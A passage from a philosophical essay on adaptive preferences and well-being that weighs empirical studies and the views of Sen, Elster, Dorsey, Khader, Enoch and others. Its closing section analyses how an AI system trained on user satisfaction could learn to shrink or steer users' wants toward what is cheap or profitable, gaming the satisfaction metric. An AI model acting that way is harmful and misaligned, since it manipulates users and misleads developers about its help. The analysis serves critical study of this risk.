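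This result counts against the idea that people soon become content with being poor. It also suggests that neither fading emotion nor a shifted scale had much effect, since either would normally have raised the ratings over time. Baber can use the result to deny premise 2, because it is not obvious that people who report lasting dissatisfaction have what they want.

It is much weaker evidence against Sen. To date the start of each spell of poverty, the economists had to leave out anyone who was already poor when first observed. Their adaptation results therefore concern people who had recently been better off, not people who, like the women of Andhra Pradesh, had never known anything else. Being poor by German standards is also milder than being malnourished, although if people do not get used to being poor, it would be surprising if adults who became malnourished got used to that.

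In the same data, about 5% of the spells of poverty began when the person became disabled, which the survey defined as having a legally attested disability of more than 30%. The estimates for these people varied a good deal from year to year, but showed no systematic recovery. This need not conflict with the finding that disabled people often rate their lives as highly as others do. The people in these estimates had become both poor and disabled, and the economists followed them only while they remained poor. Many disabled people are not poor, and have had far longer to arrange their lives around their disability. In any case, a satisfaction rating does not reveal whether a person who is satisfied with life after losing her sight wants it back.

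### Sour grapes after failure

Experiments on failure come closer to Elster's fable, because they ask people about what they failed to get. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, summarises six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants. In most of them, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback at random. Those who received poor feedback expected less happiness from a future top score than those who received good feedback. The researchers then gave everyone a top score on the real test, and both groups were equally happy with it.

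Participants seem to have protected themselves by denying that the test mattered to them. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. The researchers repeated these results in the United States and Norway, including in two preregistered studies. They think the finding fits the philosophical idea of adaptive preferences, and conclude that "what people want is restricted by what they can get".

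But the participants wrongly predicted how they would feel. They had not become people who get little from success. Baber would expect the same of the fox, who disparages the grapes but enjoys them when he gets them. The result also helps those who count only informed preferences, because they can correct a mistaken prediction like any other factual mistake.

Sen can also use this result. Someone who underestimates how good an education would be for her may never apply for one, so her choices and stated wishes will understate what she would gain. This is a serious problem for a government that relies on what people ask for. But her case is a counterexample to the preference satisfaction theory only if she would still turn the education down after learning what it would be like.

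### What people think of a restriction once it is certain

Failing a test closes an option only in the participant's mind. Kristin Laurin and other psychologists have studied how people respond when a government takes an option away, and found that the response depends largely on whether they think the decision is final.

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) reports an experiment in which 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that their government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so only if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Compared with students who read neither statement, those told the change was certain were more favourable to it (a standardised coefficient of 0.26). Those told it was merely likely were less favourable (−0.18),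 though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40) and did not appear among people who rarely drove.

The students might have reasoned that a policy with no opposition must be a good one. To rule this out, the psychologists ran a second experiment with 258 Americans, who read about a ban on using a phone while driving that was planned for either the United States or India. When people thought a ban would certainly apply to them, they said using a phone in the car was less important to them and they would mind less if they couldn't. When there was even a small chance the ban would fail, they said using a phone in the car was more important. A ban in India had neither effect.

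This is some of the better evidence for Sen and Elster, because people valued a freedom less after learning that they would certainly lose it. But it concerns only minor freedoms and the first few minutes after the news, and someone who says that phoning from the car doesn't matter to her might still do it if the ban never took effect.

The other half of the finding is awkward for Baber. If uncertainty makes people value a threatened freedom more than they otherwise would, then their eagerness for something that has just come within reach may not show how much they wanted it before. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested losing an option, not gaining one. It also seems unlikely to explain why malnourished women would want clean water. But it could matter for less basic goods, so an enthusiastic response to a new opportunity is not conclusive evidence of an old preference.

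In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin later studied real changes as they took effect. She surveyed 29 San Francisco residents just before a ban on selling plastic water bottles and 50 in the week after it (sample sizes from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*). The later group viewed the ban more favourably, but the samples were small and recruited through Facebook advertisements, so this is only suggestive.

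Her second study, of a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario, was larger and showed more clearly what changes. The smokers had first estimated how much of their smoking they did in these places. Laurin questioned 127 of them again shortly before the ban, and another 121 shortly after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, those questioned after the ban remembered smoking less in the prohibited places than they had first reported, while those questioned before it gave much the same estimates as they had originally. Those questioned after the ban had persuaded themselves that they were losing little. Their beliefs about their past had changed, but they may have wanted to smoke on patios as much as ever.

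In the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more favourable to him as had become less favourable. The shift appeared even among those who had preferred another candidate and those who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration.

These studies support Sen's suspicion that people quickly come to think better of what they are stuck with, but they do not show that anyone came to prefer it to the alternative. An opponent of Trump whose opinion of him rose from very bad to bad would presumably still have voted for someone else. On Baber's account, that voter's preference between the candidates has not changed.

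### Whether choosing something makes people prefer it

A person who settles for the best of several bad options might later come to like it more because she chose it. Psychologists have looked for this effect since 1956, when Jack Brehm devised what they call the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. Researchers measure how far apart the two ratings have moved:

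(chosen − rejected, after the choice) − (chosen − rejected, before it).

In many experiments this number was positive, which seemed to show that choosing an item made people like it more and the rejected item less. But Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that the number could be positive even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman likes a blue mug slightly more than a green one, but rates both at 5 because her ratings are imprecise. She chooses the blue mug, then rates it at 6 and the green mug at 5. The formula gives (6 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 1, although she liked the blue mug more all along.

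Researchers then designed experiments that avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is usually regarded as small to medium, and no evidence that selective publication of positive results explained it. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (2026) also treats the effect as robust, and adds that it is particularly large when the choice is difficult, for example because the options are close in value.

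These experiments mostly measure ratings, whereas Baber defines preference by what a person would choose. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) measured later choices, made for real money. They recruited 840 people in the United Kingdom, 120 of them for a baseline group. The others first chose between a gamble and an alternative that was obviously better or obviously worse. For example, one gamble paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Participants would choose it over a plainly worse gamble and reject it for a plainly better one, so the economists could control who chose it without deceiving anyone.

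All of them then had to choose between the original gamble and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. The economists excluded 132 people who had at some point picked an obviously worse gamble. The rest chose the original gamble almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it, so having chosen it did not by itself make them more likely to choose it again.

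The two findings are compatible. The first choices in the gambling experiment were easy, so participants had no reason to regret them or justify them to themselves. Brehm's participants gave up something they liked, and researchers usually attribute his effect to the discomfort of doing so. The economists did not test difficult choices, so such choices may still change what people later choose as well as how they rate it.

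Even if choosing an item does make people like it more, this gives Sen only modest support. In Brehm's experiments both items are available and people tend to like them about equally, so a small shift can reverse their ranking. The same process might have led Vasanti to think somewhat better of staying with her husband than of homelessness. But her preferences would have to change far more for her to prefer a home with beatings to a home without them, and nothing in these experiments suggests that choosing has so large an effect.

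### A study that could decide between Baber and Sen

A more decisive study would offer people something they had gone without for most of their lives and record whether they took it. Researchers could recruit women who had always worked for lower pay than men and had never applied for the men's jobs. They could offer some of them, at random, a real job at the men's wage, and give others only accurate information about such jobs. The offer would have to come with training, childcare and protection from anyone who might punish a woman for accepting, because without these she might turn down a job she wanted. The researchers would make the same offer to women of similar means who had grown up where women commonly did this work.

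Beforehand, they would separately measure the women's moods during the day, satisfaction with life and aspirations. They would also ask each woman what she means by a 5 or an 8, so that they could detect a change in how she uses the scale. To test how strongly the women preferred the new job, they could vary its wage and see how much pay each woman would give up before returning to her old job.

If 90 out of 100 women in each group accepted the offer as soon as they believed it, this would be strong evidence for Baber's view, however contented the women had seemed. If 90 accepted in the comparison group but only 40 in the deprived group, this would suggest, but not prove, that deprivation had changed what many of the deprived women preferred. Some of them might still doubt the offer or misjudge what the work was like. To reduce these doubts, the researchers could offer a paid one-month trial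 to those who refused, with their old jobs held open. Women who then chose to stay would support Baber's view that they had lacked information, although a critic could reply that the month had changed their preferences. Women who went back to the lower wage, knowing what both jobs were like and with nobody to fear, would be much harder for Baber to explain.

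## Whether the fault lies in a preference's origin or in its object

Suppose a woman finishes the paid trial month and returns to her old, lower-paid job, although she knows what both jobs are like and has nobody to fear. People who still think something has gone wrong may think the fault lies in the origin of her preference, and that she would not prefer the old job if better ones had always been open to her. Or they may think the fault lies in its object, and that hard work at low pay is a bad thing to prefer, however she came to prefer it.

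If the fault in a preference lies in how it was formed, an attitude-based theory of benefit can accommodate the complaint by discounting that preference. It cannot accommodate the complaint if the fault lies in what the person prefers.

### Adaptive preferences that seem harmless

Bruckner counts a preference as adaptive if a person has adjusted it to what is feasible for her. By that measure, most people have many such preferences. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who wants above all to compose great music, discovers that she isn't nearly talented enough, and becomes a decent philosopher instead. In time she comes to prefer philosophy to music. Bruckner uses a similar case about a career.

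For Enoch, as for Baber, settling for the best available option doesn't change a preference. If the teenager just crosses composing off her list of careers and takes the next one, philosophy, her preference hasn't adapted. It has adapted only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. In that case, too, it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

Bruckner starts from the idea that wanting something normally gives a person some reason to pursue it, though other reasons may outweigh it. He thinks we should presume the same of adaptive preferences, partly because what has happened to us so strongly affects all our preferences. The philosopher Ann Levey loves meatloaf because her mother made it well, and dislikes high heels and make-up because her brothers laughed at her when she first tried them. Bruckner doesn't call these preferences adaptive, since they are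 not responses to what was feasible. But if the influence of her mother's cooking doesn't take away Levey's reason to order meatloaf, it is unclear why a lack of musical talent should take away the teenager's reason to study philosophy.

He approves of an adaptive preference only if it passes a test of reflective endorsement, which requires that the person would approve of the preference if they thought about it, whether or not they ever do. The philosopher presumably passes. A man who can't afford to travel and so says he hates it might fail, if a little thought would make him admit that he was sulking.

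Under this test, the person herself makes the judgement. If a gifted woman aims low to avoid frustration but would stand by her modest aims on reflection, Bruckner sees nothing unworthy in them. He resists the view that someone's talents and potential determine what is worth her wanting, which would imply that this woman wastes her life.

But he admits that he has not worked out what kind of reflection counts. Someone could reflect on a set of inconsistent preferences and approve of them all. At the other extreme, requiring critical reflection with full information would ask too much, for the reasons Sobel and Rosati gave. Jayamma might approve of her acceptance of low pay after an hour's quiet thought but reject it after a month of talking to women who earned as much as men, so we can't say whether she passes until we know which kind of reflection counts.

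A person's approval of a preference can adapt along with it. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man from a religious community that abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are closed to him. He may then come to prefer being a man who prefers women, because the community also restricts what sort of person he can be. If his preferences about his preferences adapt at every level, he will endorse his preference for women wholeheartedly, but this endorsement will be poor evidence that the life suits him.

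### Dorsey's two tests

Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences are a red herring. He accepts that some of them are bad to have, but denies that they are bad *because* they are adaptive.

Dorsey sets two conditions for an explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences. First, it must distinguish them from all the other preferences that people owe to chance. Someone who grows up in Brazil will probably care more about football than cricket, and would have cared more about cricket if they had grown up in India, but nobody thinks this is a defect. Second, the explanation must keep adaptation relevant. If a preference would be just as bad had it arisen in some other way, its being adaptive has nothing to do with what is wrong with it. Dorsey considers four candidate explanations and rejects them all.

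Nussbaum's explanation is roughly that these preferences are faulty because they conflict with an objective standard. This easily meets the first condition, because accepting unequal pay conflicts with her list of central capabilities and liking football does not. Dorsey's example of a young trumpet player shows why the explanation has trouble with the second. The school band has enough trumpets, so the boy takes up the trombone, and a few years later he would choose it over the trumpet. His preference has adapted as much as Jayamma's, but no plausible list of goods ranks one brass instrument above another, so an objective theorist would find no fault with it. Now suppose a rich woman with every opportunity decides, after hearing a charismatic speaker, that women should earn less than men. Her preference conflicts with the list as much as Jayamma's does, though she didn't form it because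 her options were limited. The conflict with the list explains what is wrong with both women's preferences, so adaptation adds nothing to the explanation.

Nussbaum could accept most of this, since her objection to Jayamma's preference already rests on the list.

Elster and Colburn both object to sour grapes because the preference lacks autonomy. Dorsey's counterexample is a diabetic whose illness becomes part of who he is. He could never have been rid of it, and we can imagine that he has come to prefer his life with it, knows why, and stands by the preference. The preference seems to be as much his own as any could be. Critics who find it troubling therefore need another explanation, while those who don't must accept that an adaptive preference can be unobjectionable.

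A stricter definition of autonomy might exclude him, but it would exclude too many others. If autonomous preferences must be independent of a person's circumstances, nobody has any. If they must be free of hidden influences, as Colburn proposes, an advertisement can undermine autonomy just as a closed option can, and adaptation is only one hidden influence among many.

People often favour what they have just because they have it, a tendency known as status quo bias. A critic might say that adaptation is an instance of this bias and that it violates a principle Dorsey calls Independence. Roughly, this is the principle that a person's ranking of two options should not depend on which of them she has or can get. On this explanation, adaptation remains relevant because availability distorts the ranking.

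However, Independence also seems to rule out preferences that nobody objects to. A man may prefer his wife to every other woman and know that he would have felt the same about somebody else if he had met her first. Most people prefer their own friends and home town in much the same way. If these attachments are not irrational, a ranking can depend on what a person has without being defective, and the critic still has to say what makes adaptive preferences different.

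A critic could insist, without a deeper explanation, that it is simply bad to prefer something because the alternatives are closed. That would make adaptation relevant, but it wouldn't explain why a preference formed this way is worse than one formed by chance. Suppose two girls love chess, one because her town had no other club and the other because her elder sister played. Both would probably have had different hobbies in a different town or family. It would be odd to call only the first girl's love of chess defective, and even odder to do so without giving a reason.

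### Whether adaptation is an error in reasoning

Dorsey's argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as his list of candidates. Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies with a narrower charge of irrationality. Suppose a man buying a car cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior because he has a long commute. He then finds that the efficient car is unavailable. If he now decides that the interior matters more, he has made a mistake, because his commute is just as long as before. He has a good reason to buy a different car, but no reason to change his mind about what makes a car good.

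Enoch makes a similar diagnosis. If someone offered you a lot of money to believe that the number of stars is even, you might have good reason to want to believe it, but you would have no evidence that it was true. Likewise, a frustrated composer may have good reason to want to lose her desire for a musical career, but this gives her no reason to think less of music. Enoch concludes that many adaptive preferences are irrational in one respect, though adapting may still be the best thing to do and may even help people survive under oppression.

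This is a better answer to Dorsey than Independence, because it doesn't imply that a man is at fault for loving his wife. It applies only when a preference rests on reasons and the person revises those reasons for no good cause. The trombonist might have grown to love the low notes by playing them, which is not a mistake. But if he used to want the trumpet because it gets the solos, still loves playing solos, and now tells everyone that solos are vulgar, he is making the car buyer's mistake. Adaptation is still relevant, because the error is treating unavailability as a reason of the wrong sort.

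But the error in reasoning has little to do with benefit. Someone can reason badly about cars and still end up with one he enjoys for years, and faultless reasoning from what a person believes can lead to a disastrous preference. On Eftekhari's account, some adapted people have reasoned badly, but we would need a further argument to show that getting what they now want does them less good.

### Khader's view that both matter

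Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development work with poor and oppressed women, combines origin and object. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book of that name, she uses "adaptive preference" only for preferences that meet three conditions:

- The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it under conditions that do not help people to flourish.
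- We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and lived under better conditions.

By this definition, the philosopher and the trombonist do not have adaptive preferences, because there is nothing wrong with what they prefer. Khader uses the example of a bullfighter to show that the object of a preference isn't enough to make it adaptive either. Bullfighting can cripple or kill a man, so his preference for it conflicts with basic flourishing. But if he grew up with money, an education and several safer careers to choose from, we would hardly want a public agency to reform his preferences. We may feel differently about a man who prefers equally dangerous work and has known only destitution, so the difference seems to lie in where their preferences came from.

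Dorsey denies that the bullfighter case shows that a preference's origin is part of what makes it bad. If the risk of an early death is bad for the poor man whatever he wants, it should be bad for the rich man too. If the rich man's love of bullfighting makes the risk worth taking, the same love should count for as much in the poor man. We may still treat them differently for other reasons. The rich man has clearly had the chance to do something else, so we can be more confident that he knows what he wants, and society owes the poor man the decent options that the rich man already has.

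This seems right about what benefits the two men, but it weakens Khader's account less than it may appear to. She wants to know which preferences public institutions should try to change, and for that purpose it matters whether a person would probably change her mind under better conditions, which her third condition directly addresses. She also avoids saying that bad conditions *cause* the preferences, because she doesn't want to portray women as mere victims. Her second condition therefore concerns the setting in which a preference formed, and could apply to a preference the woman would have formed anywhere. So Dorsey could accept much of her advice to institutions and still deny that adaptation makes a preference bad.

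As a remedy, Khader proposes that outsiders work out with the women themselves what flourishing requires, starting from a deliberately vague idea of it. She warns that outsiders may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation, or overlook trade-offs that others have forced on a woman. In one of her examples, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because she could lose her income and her physical safety if she angers him. She has no preference for running the risk. The reviewer wonders more generally why we should call preferences like this adaptive when nothing is wrong with them and the fault is in the available choices.

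The method works well when the women already want to flourish and disagree with their helpers only about how. Khader admits that people who do not want to flourish are a difficult case. They are also the people critics of attitude-based theories need for their argument. If a woman rejects basic flourishing even after thinking it over in good circumstances, she no longer meets the third condition, so Khader's definition does not cover her. Anyone who still thinks she is missing something good must be relying on the first condition alone.

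### Better for her later, worse for her earlier

The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. She is interested in transformative experiences, which change what a person values.

Suppose an eighteen-year-old woman wants to be a doctor but can't get to a medical school, and stays on her family's farm. By forty, she loves farming and has no interest in medicine. The invented scores below show how good each life is for her, judged by what she values at each age.

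| Judged by what she values | Life as a farmer | Life as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| At eighteen | 4 | 9 |
| At forty | 9 | 4 |

Becoming a doctor at forty would not be good for the farmer as she now is. But it may also be true that she would have been better off if, at eighteen, she had started a life that led to medicine and acquired the values that went with it. Terlazzo thinks both claims hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. A preference theorist can therefore respect the farmer's present wants and still regret that medical school was closed to her.

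This helps with the earlier example of the woman who swaps five frustrated desires for five she can satisfy. She has lost a good deal judged by her earlier desires, though nothing judged by her new ones. The theorist still has to explain why the earlier desires should count once she no longer has them, since someone who wanted to drive trains at six and is a happy teacher at forty doesn't seem to have suffered a misfortune.

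Dorsey considers a similar choice elsewhere. A woman called Faith can become an astronaut, as she wants to, or take a pill that will make her value being a pilot just as much. He accepts that she would be equally well off either way, since in each life she would have what she valued. But he thinks it is in her interest to become an astronaut, because a person has more reason to fit the world to her values than to fit her values to the world. Someone with an attitude-based theory may find this hard to accept, because if the two lives are equally good for her, it is not obvious what she would lose by taking the pill.

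Terlazzo's two viewpoints are also less useful for people who never had an earlier preference. The women of Andhra Pradesh, for example, had no earlier wish for clean water to look back to. We could ask what they would have valued if they had grown up with clean water, but that question is about a different upbringing, not an earlier point in their own lives.

### Origin as evidence and as a wrong

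We may have reason to care about a preference's origin even if it doesn't determine how much a person benefits from satisfying that preference. Pettigrew gives the example of a lesbian in Britain in 2012, two years before same-sex couples could marry there. She prefers to stay unmarried, and she formed this preference because she could not marry the woman she loved.

Knowing this gives us *evidence* that her preference may change. Suppose that, of 100 women like her, 60 want to marry once the law allows it. Of 100 women who could always have married and preferred not to, only 10 change their minds over the same period. (The figures are invented.) Before the law changes, all 200 say they prefer not to marry, but the first 100 women's answers are a much less reliable guide to what they will want when they have the choice. Officials who concluded in 2012 that there was no demand for same-sex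 marriage would have been wrong about the facts, whatever their theory of well-being.

There is a limit to how much evidence a preference's history can provide. If the woman is free to marry in 2014, talks it over with her partner, and still prefers not to, we have learned most of what we could from her history. The same is true of the worker who returns to her old job after the trial month. Some origins are also poor evidence of a problem in the first place. Enoch imagines that a kidnapper locks him in a room for years with little in it except a piano. He learns to love playing and keeps playing after his release. The kidnapping gives us little reason to doubt that playing is good for him.

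Dorsey's argument is compatible with all this, because a sign that something may be wrong need not be the problem itself. A doctor takes a fever seriously without assuming the fever is the disease.

The history of the woman's preference may also include a wrong that somebody did to her. Enoch illustrates this with a version of the fable in which the fox could reach the grapes and was entitled to them, but Aesop took them away for the sake of his story, and the fox then stopped wanting them. Aesop has wronged the fox, and the fact that the fox no longer minds doesn't excuse him. In the same way, if the marriage law was unjust, it wronged the woman in 2012 even if she was happily single. By contrast, nobody wronged the teenager who lacked the talent to compose.

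The injustice, rather than the adaptation, gives us a good reason to treat the two preferences differently. A second woman, who still wanted to marry throughout 2012, had the same complaint against the law. Adaptation may add something if the people who closed the option also shaped what the first woman wanted. Enoch compares someone who acts on such a preference to "a pawn in someone else's game". She might reasonably resent their influence when she discovers it, even if she does not want her old preference back.

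A wrong does not always call for interfering with the victim's choices. Enoch points out that if a woman has chosen the best of a bad set of options, taking that option away without improving the others would compound the wrong.

### Whether origin can determine benefit

The most ambitious claim is that a preference's origin helps *determine* how much a person benefits from having it satisfied. On a simple view, the origin makes no difference. Enoch compares a preference to an itch, which gives us a reason to scratch whether it came from wool or from a mosquito. If preferences are like that, a woman who wants to stay unmarried benefits from staying unmarried, no matter why she wants to.

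One could instead think of preferences as responses to reasons, so that a preference formed for a bad reason counts for less. Enoch grants that this view is possible but doubts that a preference theorist has much motive to adopt it. Once the theory includes standards for good reasons, it loses much of its advantage over a theory that directly specifies which things are good.

Enoch connects origin with benefit in another way. He thinks autonomy, in which a person shapes her life by her own deep commitments, makes a life better in that respect. Acting on a preference shaped by injustice does not add this value. His main example is a woman in a very patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She has the final say over what she eats, and she may fully approve of her choice. But Enoch thinks the choice adds no autonomy to her life, because she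 has the commitment behind it only because she is a victim of injustice.

This makes origin matter to well-being, though in a limited way. Suppose a choice is worth 10 to a person because of what she gets from it, and another 2 because she made it autonomously. (Enoch gives no such numbers.) If injustice shaped her preference, the choice is worth 10 instead of 12. It is still good for her, and an option that gave her less might be worth less overall even if she chose it autonomously. The worst thing about the hungry woman's situation is her hunger, and her lack of autonomy can't explain that.

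Some critics, including Khader, also object that it is insulting to call oppressed women's preferences non-autonomous. Enoch replies that the fault lies in the woman's situation, not in her. The reviewer of Khader's book adds that even if it would be wrong to tell people to abandon their culture, this can't show that their preferences are autonomous.

Pettigrew's objections are more serious. He describes a gay man who likes to solve his problems alone, but can't overcome his society's homophobia without help. The man reluctantly joins a group of activists, comes to value working with them, and would now rather defeat the oppression with them than by himself. Injustice closed the option he used to prefer, and his preference adapted, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices non-autonomous. Pettigrew also imagines a sexist society that lets boys do as they like, but corrects girls when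 they are selfish or cruel. The girls grow up with much better values than the boys. It would be strange to conclude that the women's kindness is less their own because an unjust society taught it to them.

Enoch could reply in two ways. He says that injustice has to shape the preference "in the appropriate way", which is how he excludes the kidnapped pianist, and that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it with a clear understanding of how it arose. The first reply doesn't fit the activist well, because his preference, unlike the pianist's, is a direct response to injustice. The activist has probably endorsed his preference with that understanding, but if this is enough for him, Enoch has to explain why endorsement isn't enough for the hungry woman. He could say that her endorsement is itself a product of the injustice, or that she doesn't understand how she came to have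 the preference. The second answer would make the theory depend again on what she would think if she were better informed.

Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. He imagines a society in which women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward pursuing their own interests. Each sex comes to want the roles it gets, and neither wants anything extreme. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether the women's satisfaction should count in its favour. But on Enoch's account, whether it should count depends on whether injustice shaped their preferences, which brings back the question of whether the society is unjust.

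Most people would be willing to break the circle by judging the society on other grounds, such as whether the law bars women from the men's roles or employers pay women less for equal work. A welfarist can't do this, because they have to know which wants count before judging any law or wage.

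## When an AI system can change what a user wants

People sometimes try to change what others want, though as far as anyone knows, nobody tried to make Jayamma accept her wages. Philosophers were asking whether changing people's wants could benefit anyone long before AI systems could do it.

### Resignation that suits the rulers

Elster contrasts sour grapes with manipulation, in which someone changes another person's wants for the manipulator's own purposes. The results can look the same, because rulers benefit when their subjects give up hope of better rulers.

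In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the most insidious exercise of power may be to shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance. Elster finds this ambiguous, because it could mean either that rulers deliberately make their subjects resigned or only that they benefit from the resignation. He doubts that rulers can produce much resignation on purpose, and thinks oppressed people often invent the justification for their oppression themselves. In that case, the rulers' benefit does not explain why their subjects are resigned.

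Lukes can reply that power doesn't require a plan, since he allows that groups may exercise it unconsciously or by failing to act. A government that closes schools to save money may unintentionally leave people with low expectations, but it is still responsible for closing the schools. Some of the disagreement is about what to call power. But Elster's demand for a mechanism seems fair. Anyone who says that people are resigned *because* it suits their rulers should be able to explain how the benefit to the rulers helps cause the resignation.

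### Creating a want in order to satisfy it

Someone might also change another person's wants out of kindness. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* quotes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit tells you he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you "ample supplies". In Parfit's version, neither the craving nor the drug feels pleasant or unpleasant, as long as the next dose comes promptly.

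A summative theory, which adds up satisfied desires, seems to imply that you would benefit from an addictive drug with a reliable supply. If each morning's craving counts for 10 and you satisfy it at once, the addiction adds 3,650 points a year. Parfit takes this as a reason to prefer a global theory, which counts only what you want for your life as a whole. Most people would rather not live as addicts, even with a reliable supply. This is a good answer as long as the drug doesn't change your global preferences. If a second injection made you prefer an addict's life to any other, a global theory based on your new preferences would also imply that the addiction benefits you.

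Christoph Fehige gives a more general answer in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Fehige thinks we have done her no good. He writes that we have obligations "to make preferrers satisfied", but none "to make satisfied preferrers". In his view, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and a frustrated preference is worse than none.

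This deals with the addict, but it makes adaptation harder to criticise. Fehige would score the woman with ten equal desires, five of them frustrated, at −5. Her score rises to 0 whether she gets the five things she lacks or stops wanting them, so on his view the two outcomes are equally good for her, other things being equal. A summative theorist could at least say that satisfying all ten desires would have been better for her than losing five. Fehige might reply that other things are rarely equal, because most people would also object to somebody else removing their desires.

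Zinke considers an objection of this kind involving people who have preferences about their own preferences. She imagines a teenager, Ann, who wants to be a pop star, sings terribly, and wants nobody to talk her out of her ambition. Her parents seem unable to change the ambition without frustrating her wish that they leave it alone. Zinke answers that they should first remove the wish that nobody interfere, and only then the wish to be a pop star, so that they never act against a preference Ann still has. She grants that this might fail if Ann's wish that nobody interfere also applies to itself. Even then, enough newly satisfied preferences could outweigh the one that her parents violate.

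Zinke's procedure works only if a preference stops counting once the person has lost it. But Ann's wish was about her future, so someone who thinks earlier preferences still count can say that her parents acted against that wish, even though she no longer minds.

Zinke thinks it can be right to satisfy people by changing what they want. No number of singing lessons would help Ann, so her parents might interest her in painting or sport. Or a couple may have money for only one honeymoon when one of them wants the sea and the other the mountains. They can both be satisfied only if one of them comes to want something different. But a preference utilitarian, who thinks we should produce as much preference satisfaction as possible, should apparently go much further and connect everyone to what Zinke calls a "preference adjustment machine". The machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences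 and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If there is an even number of fish in the Amazon, she will passionately want the number to be even.

Most people would want a rule against this. Zinke suggests that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. She doubts that preference utilitarians can justify this rule, because the obvious reasons for it concern autonomy, and they value only the satisfaction of preferences. Someone who holds an attitude-based theory of benefit but also cares separately about autonomy can accept the rule more easily. But they would be objecting that the machine violates people's autonomy, and it could do that while also doing them a great deal of good.

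### Judging a life by earlier or later preferences

Whether the machine benefits someone depends on which of her preferences we use to judge the result, as with the farmer who once wanted to be a doctor. Voorhoeve gives a more ordinary example in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, acquire a banker's tastes and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve rates each life from 0, the worst Paul can imagine, to 1, the best. A life is worth 0.8 to Paul if he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst.

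| Life | Judged by Paul the artist | Judged by Paul the banker |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist, with an artist's tastes | 0.8 | (not given) |
| Successful banker, with a banker's tastes | 0.3 | 1 |

Business school raises Paul's welfare from 0.8 to 1 if we judge each life by the preferences he would have while living it, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3 if we judge both lives by his present preferences.

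Voorhoeve finds a serious drawback in each method. Judging Paul only by the tastes he ends up with ignores that people care about what sort of person they become. But if we keep judging him by his preferences as an artist, we use values he no longer holds. Averaging the two doesn't help much. If Paul spent thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, a time-weighted average could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would benefit him, though he now sees no point in them. Voorhoeve concludes that a public measure of welfare should probably use a list of goods that people with different values can recognise.

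This problem arises when a person's standard for judging their options changes, not whenever their tastes do. If a woman who has always judged restaurants by how much pleasure they give her moves from fish to steak, we can go on using her own standard. The problem arises in Paul's case even though Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced Paul or impaired his thinking. Voorhoeve allows that if somebody had, we might have reason to discount Paul's later view.

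### How an AI system differs from circumstances

An AI system's behaviour can depend on whether its users adapt, whereas a village's water is equally dirty whether or not the villagers get used to it. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which they score what the system does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If they score a system by how satisfied its users are, and users with modest wants are easier to satisfy, training strengthens any behaviour that makes users' wants more modest. The higher score helps cause the behaviour that changes people, even if no developer intended to change anyone. Elster found this kind of mechanism missing in Lukes.

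An AI system can also choose which want to create in a user. Being unable to reach the grapes could only make the fox want them less. An assistant that talks to someone every day can try many suggestions, repeat the ones that work on her, and steer her towards wanting whatever is cheapest to provide or most profitable for the company that runs the assistant.

An AI system that changes what a user wants may also change the measure by which developers judge its help. Suppose a clinic judges a physiotherapist by whether his patients can climb stairs. He gains nothing by persuading them that stairs don't matter. If the clinic instead judges him by how satisfied his patients are, persuasion may work better than exercises, and the clinic's figures won't show which he used. Developers who rely on clicks, ratings or repeat visits have the same problem. A rise in use may not even reflect enjoyment.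 Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reports that people in long-running studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, which is uncomfortably close to Parfit's drug example.

### Closing options and shaping wants

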